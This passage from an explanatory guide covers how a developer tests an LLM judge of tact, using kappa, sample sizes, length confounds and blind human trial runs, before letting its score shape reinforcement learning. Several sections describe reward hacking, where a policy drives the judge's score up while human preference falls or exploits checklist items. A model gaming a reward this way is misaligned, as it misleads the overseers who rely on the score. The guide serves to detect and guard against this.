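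| | Expert: condescending | Expert: not condescending |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: condescending | 1 | 5 |
| Judge: not condescending | 5 | 89 |

The judge flagged only one of the six replies that the expert considered condescending. Its labels match the expert's on 90 of the 100 replies, but a judge that never flagged anything would have matched on 94.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

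κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Each grader flags 6% of the replies. If they did so independently, they would both flag 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% and both pass 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%, so chance agreement is 88.72%. Their observed agreement is 90%. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is then (0.9 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. The judge that never flags anything gets 0.

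The same raw agreement can give a respectable kappa when the verdicts are more evenly split. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a judge agreed with one human reviewer on 89.5% of 200 verdicts on exam answers, with a kappa of 0.69.

Kappa depends on how common the fault is, even if the judge doesn't change. A judge that catches 90% of condescending replies and passes 90% of the rest has a kappa of 0.80 when half the replies are condescending, but 0.47 when 6% are. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) attributes part of a modest kappa between two clinicians to this effect. The developer should therefore report kappa together with the share of faults caught and the share of good replies wrongly flagged.

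*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for kappa and notes that many texts recommend 0.80. But experts often fall short of that. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional questions, the kappa between two experts was 0.59, and the best judges matched it. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but both kappas were only about 0.4. When people agree this little, a judge that matches them may be as good as another human grader and still be too noisy to train on.

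An average over several criteria can hide poor agreement on one of them. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a panel of judges checked replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The panel's overall kappa with human consensus was 0.74, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. Each item on a tact checklist therefore needs to be tested separately.

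Choosing a judge for its agreement with the majority also settles disputes that the developer may want to keep open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same Thai law essays. Where the rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two coherent readings, and 22 of the models sided with the majority. A developer who picks a judge this way will get one that approves of "Try not to worry", because the nurse and the surgeon approved of it and only the former patient did not.

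### How many examples the test needs

The table below shows 95% intervals for two results at three sample sizes. In each case the judge agrees with the expert on 80% of replies, 4% of the replies are condescending, and the judge catches three quarters of those.

| Replies graded | Interval for agreement | Condescending replies | Interval for the share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67–89% | 2 | Too few to estimate |
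| 200 | 74–85% | 8 | 41–93% |
| 1,000 | 77–82% | 40 | 60–86% |

Fifty replies are enough to identify a hopeless judge but not to tell a mediocre one from a good one. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used 30 documents. Most judges reached fair agreement after seeing an expert's explanations, but the confidence intervals were too wide to rely on. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 samples to measure cleanly how well their judge's scores tracked the expert's. Such intervals also assume that cases are independent, so ten replies to the same biopsy question provide less evidence than ten replies to different questions.

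Condescending replies are easier to find among those that users or filters have flagged. These can show what share of condescending replies the judge catches, but only for the kinds that users or filters noticed. The random sample shows how often the judge flags good replies. If it catches 75% of condescending replies and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, then in 1,000 ordinary replies, 40 of them condescending, it will flag 30 condescending replies and 48 good ones. Only 38% of its flags will be right, which is good enough for choosing replies to inspect but far too low for a gate.

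### Is it tact or something that goes with tact?

A score can agree with experts because it tracks a feature that happens to accompany tact in the bank. Suppose the bank holds 300 pairs, and the more tactful reply is the longer one in 200 of them. A judge picks the tactful reply in 216 pairs, or 72%. That looks promising until the developer splits the pairs by length:

| | Pairs | Judge correct |
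|---|---|---|
| The tactful reply is longer | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| The tactful reply is shorter | 100 | 36 (36%) |

This judge mostly prefers long replies. Simply choosing the longer reply every time would have scored 67%.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) builds the check into its test set. The creative texts in each of its 1,800 pairs are grammatical, factually accurate and matched in length, so a judge can't succeed by detecting those features. A developer could likewise pair replies that are equally accurate and within 10% of each other in length.

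Features other than length need checking too. The writing-quality reward model was right 99.8% of the time on one part of its benchmark, which paired human writing with AI imitations. A commercial detector of AI text, which had learned nothing about quality, scored 100% on the same pairs. On pairs in which people had written both texts, the reward model scored 67.3%, the same as GPT-4o with five examples. Without the part that a detector can solve, the reward model's overall lead over GPT-4o falls from 20 points to about 10, so it had learned something about good writing, but less than the 20-point lead suggests.

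For tact, the developer should preferably have some new graders judge the held-out cases. Agreement among several language-model judges is no substitute, since they can all make the same mistake.

### Pushing on the score before relying on it

A score that passes these tests has still been tested only on ordinary replies. The easiest way to find out what happens when replies are optimized for the score is to use it to pick among candidates. Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 drafts, generated 20 edited versions of each, and discarded any version that scored below its draft. Nine professional writers, three per set, then ranked the draft, a random remaining edit and the top-scoring edit without being told which was which. The top-scoring edit had the best average rank (1.58), ahead of the random edit (2.09) and the draft (2.26).

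Larger score differences also predicted writers' preferences more reliably. A writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when their scores differed by half a point or less on a ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. GRPO can turn a half-point difference into a large advantage, so a developer might treat differences that small as ties.

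Choosing the best of 20 replies applies only mild optimization pressure, equivalent to a KL divergence of about 2 nats from the original policy. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, so the next test is a trial run on a copy. The developer saves the copy at intervals and asks people to compare its replies with those from earlier versions, without telling them which is which. If the score and human preference rise together, the score has held up so far. If only the score rises, training has passed the point where the score tracks what people prefer.

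Ye and Benton used a version of this test throughout training. Every 50 steps they collected about 100 expert gradings, and they updated the judge if the expert's average score had fallen by more than one standard deviation. Their runs show why measuring agreement before training isn't enough. Among similar judges, those whose scores tracked the expert's more closely usually gave better results. But in later rounds the expert's scores sometimes fell even though the judge's scores still correlated positively with them.

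One hundred comparisons by human graders give only a rough estimate. If the graders prefer the newer replies in 60 of 100 pairs, the 95% interval runs from 50% to 69%. A trial run therefore requires either collecting several hundred comparisons at a few points or acting only on large changes.

### A reliability threshold for each criterion

Instead of accepting or rejecting a whole checklist, a developer could let each item count only when it is trustworthy. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, include such a rule in their training method. For each question, the policy writes eight responses, and an item affects the update only if

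- its reliability, fixed before training, is at least 0.8,
- the judge returns a valid score for at least six of the eight responses, and
- the standard deviation of those scores is more than 5% of the item's range.

The last condition prevents GRPO-style rescaling from magnifying trivial differences. For yes/no items, it excludes only cases where all responses get the same verdict, because a single different verdict already produces a standard deviation of about 33%.

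A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the full method improved from 64.5 to 71.9 on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, and from 42.8% to 47.6% on GPQA-Diamond. Ordinary checklist training reached 69.4 and 45.2%. However, these results don't test the 0.8 threshold, because the researchers set the reliability of every item to 1 and the threshold never excluded any. Ordinary checklist training also averaged only over active items, and the experiments that removed parts of the method removed parts other than the threshold.

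The 0.8 cut-off is therefore a design choice without evidence behind it. It would also be strict for tact. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts' agreement reached only 0.69 even on whether a supporter gave unsolicited advice. If reliability meant agreement between experts, a cut-off of 0.8 would exclude most of what a developer wants to measure. Requiring different levels of evidence for different uses seems more sensible.

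### From watching to rewarding

The sequence below draws on these papers, but none of them proposes or tests it as a whole, and the numbers are judgement calls. It is based on the principle that a score should gain influence over training only as fast as the evidence for it grows.

| Use of the score | Evidence needed to begin | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Watched: it alerts people but doesn't affect training | About 200 graded replies; kappa clearly above 0; it detects deliberately blunter replies | It misses declines that people notice |
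| Constraint: a floor on the average, or a gate for a narrow item | About 1,000 graded replies, including at least 40 with the fault; it passes the length check; people prefer the replies it selects | Human verdicts fall while the score stays at its level, or a gate rejects many good replies |
| Reward term: higher scores earn more | A trial run, as long as the planned one, in which blind human verdicts rise with the score | The score rises but human verdicts don't |

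A score can work as a floor but not as a gate, or the reverse, because a floor requires an accurate average, while a gate requires accurate judgments of individual replies.

Even after a successful trial, the developer should limit the tact term, because the trial covers only the range of scores it reached. For example, the developer could give no additional credit for scores above the highest one at which human verdicts were still improving.

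Promotion also has to be reversible, because the evidence for it can go out of date. Ye and Benton found that a judge's agreement with the expert declined during training, and declined faster for judges that were easier to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) raises but does not settle the possibility that this happens because a fine-tuned judge increasingly shares its original model's preferences on replies unlike those it learned from. The developer should therefore grade a fresh sample at regular intervals and repeat the agreement test after any change to the judge, its instructions or the policy's starting model.

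When the problem is a single identifiable trick, the developer may not need to demote the whole score. Li and colleagues turn exploited checklist items into vetoes. When they find no trick, they sharpen the checklist using the main difference between the highest-scoring response and a reference answer. Of the methods they tested, only this one had a win rate against the reference answers that kept rising through 300 steps. It needs good reference answers, which for tact means replies that several graders have approved.

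Suppose the condescension score has become a reward term after a successful trial. At step 300 of the main run, people clearly prefer the new replies to the old ones. By step 600 the score has risen again, but people prefer the step 300 replies in 55% of 620 blind comparisons. The developer should return to the version saved at step 300, since Ye and Benton found this kind of damage hard to reverse by further training. The developer should then remove the score from the reward and use it as a floor, set at the level it had reached. If a fresh sample shows that the judge now misses half of the condescending replies, the floor isn't safe either, and the developer should go back to only monitoring the score.
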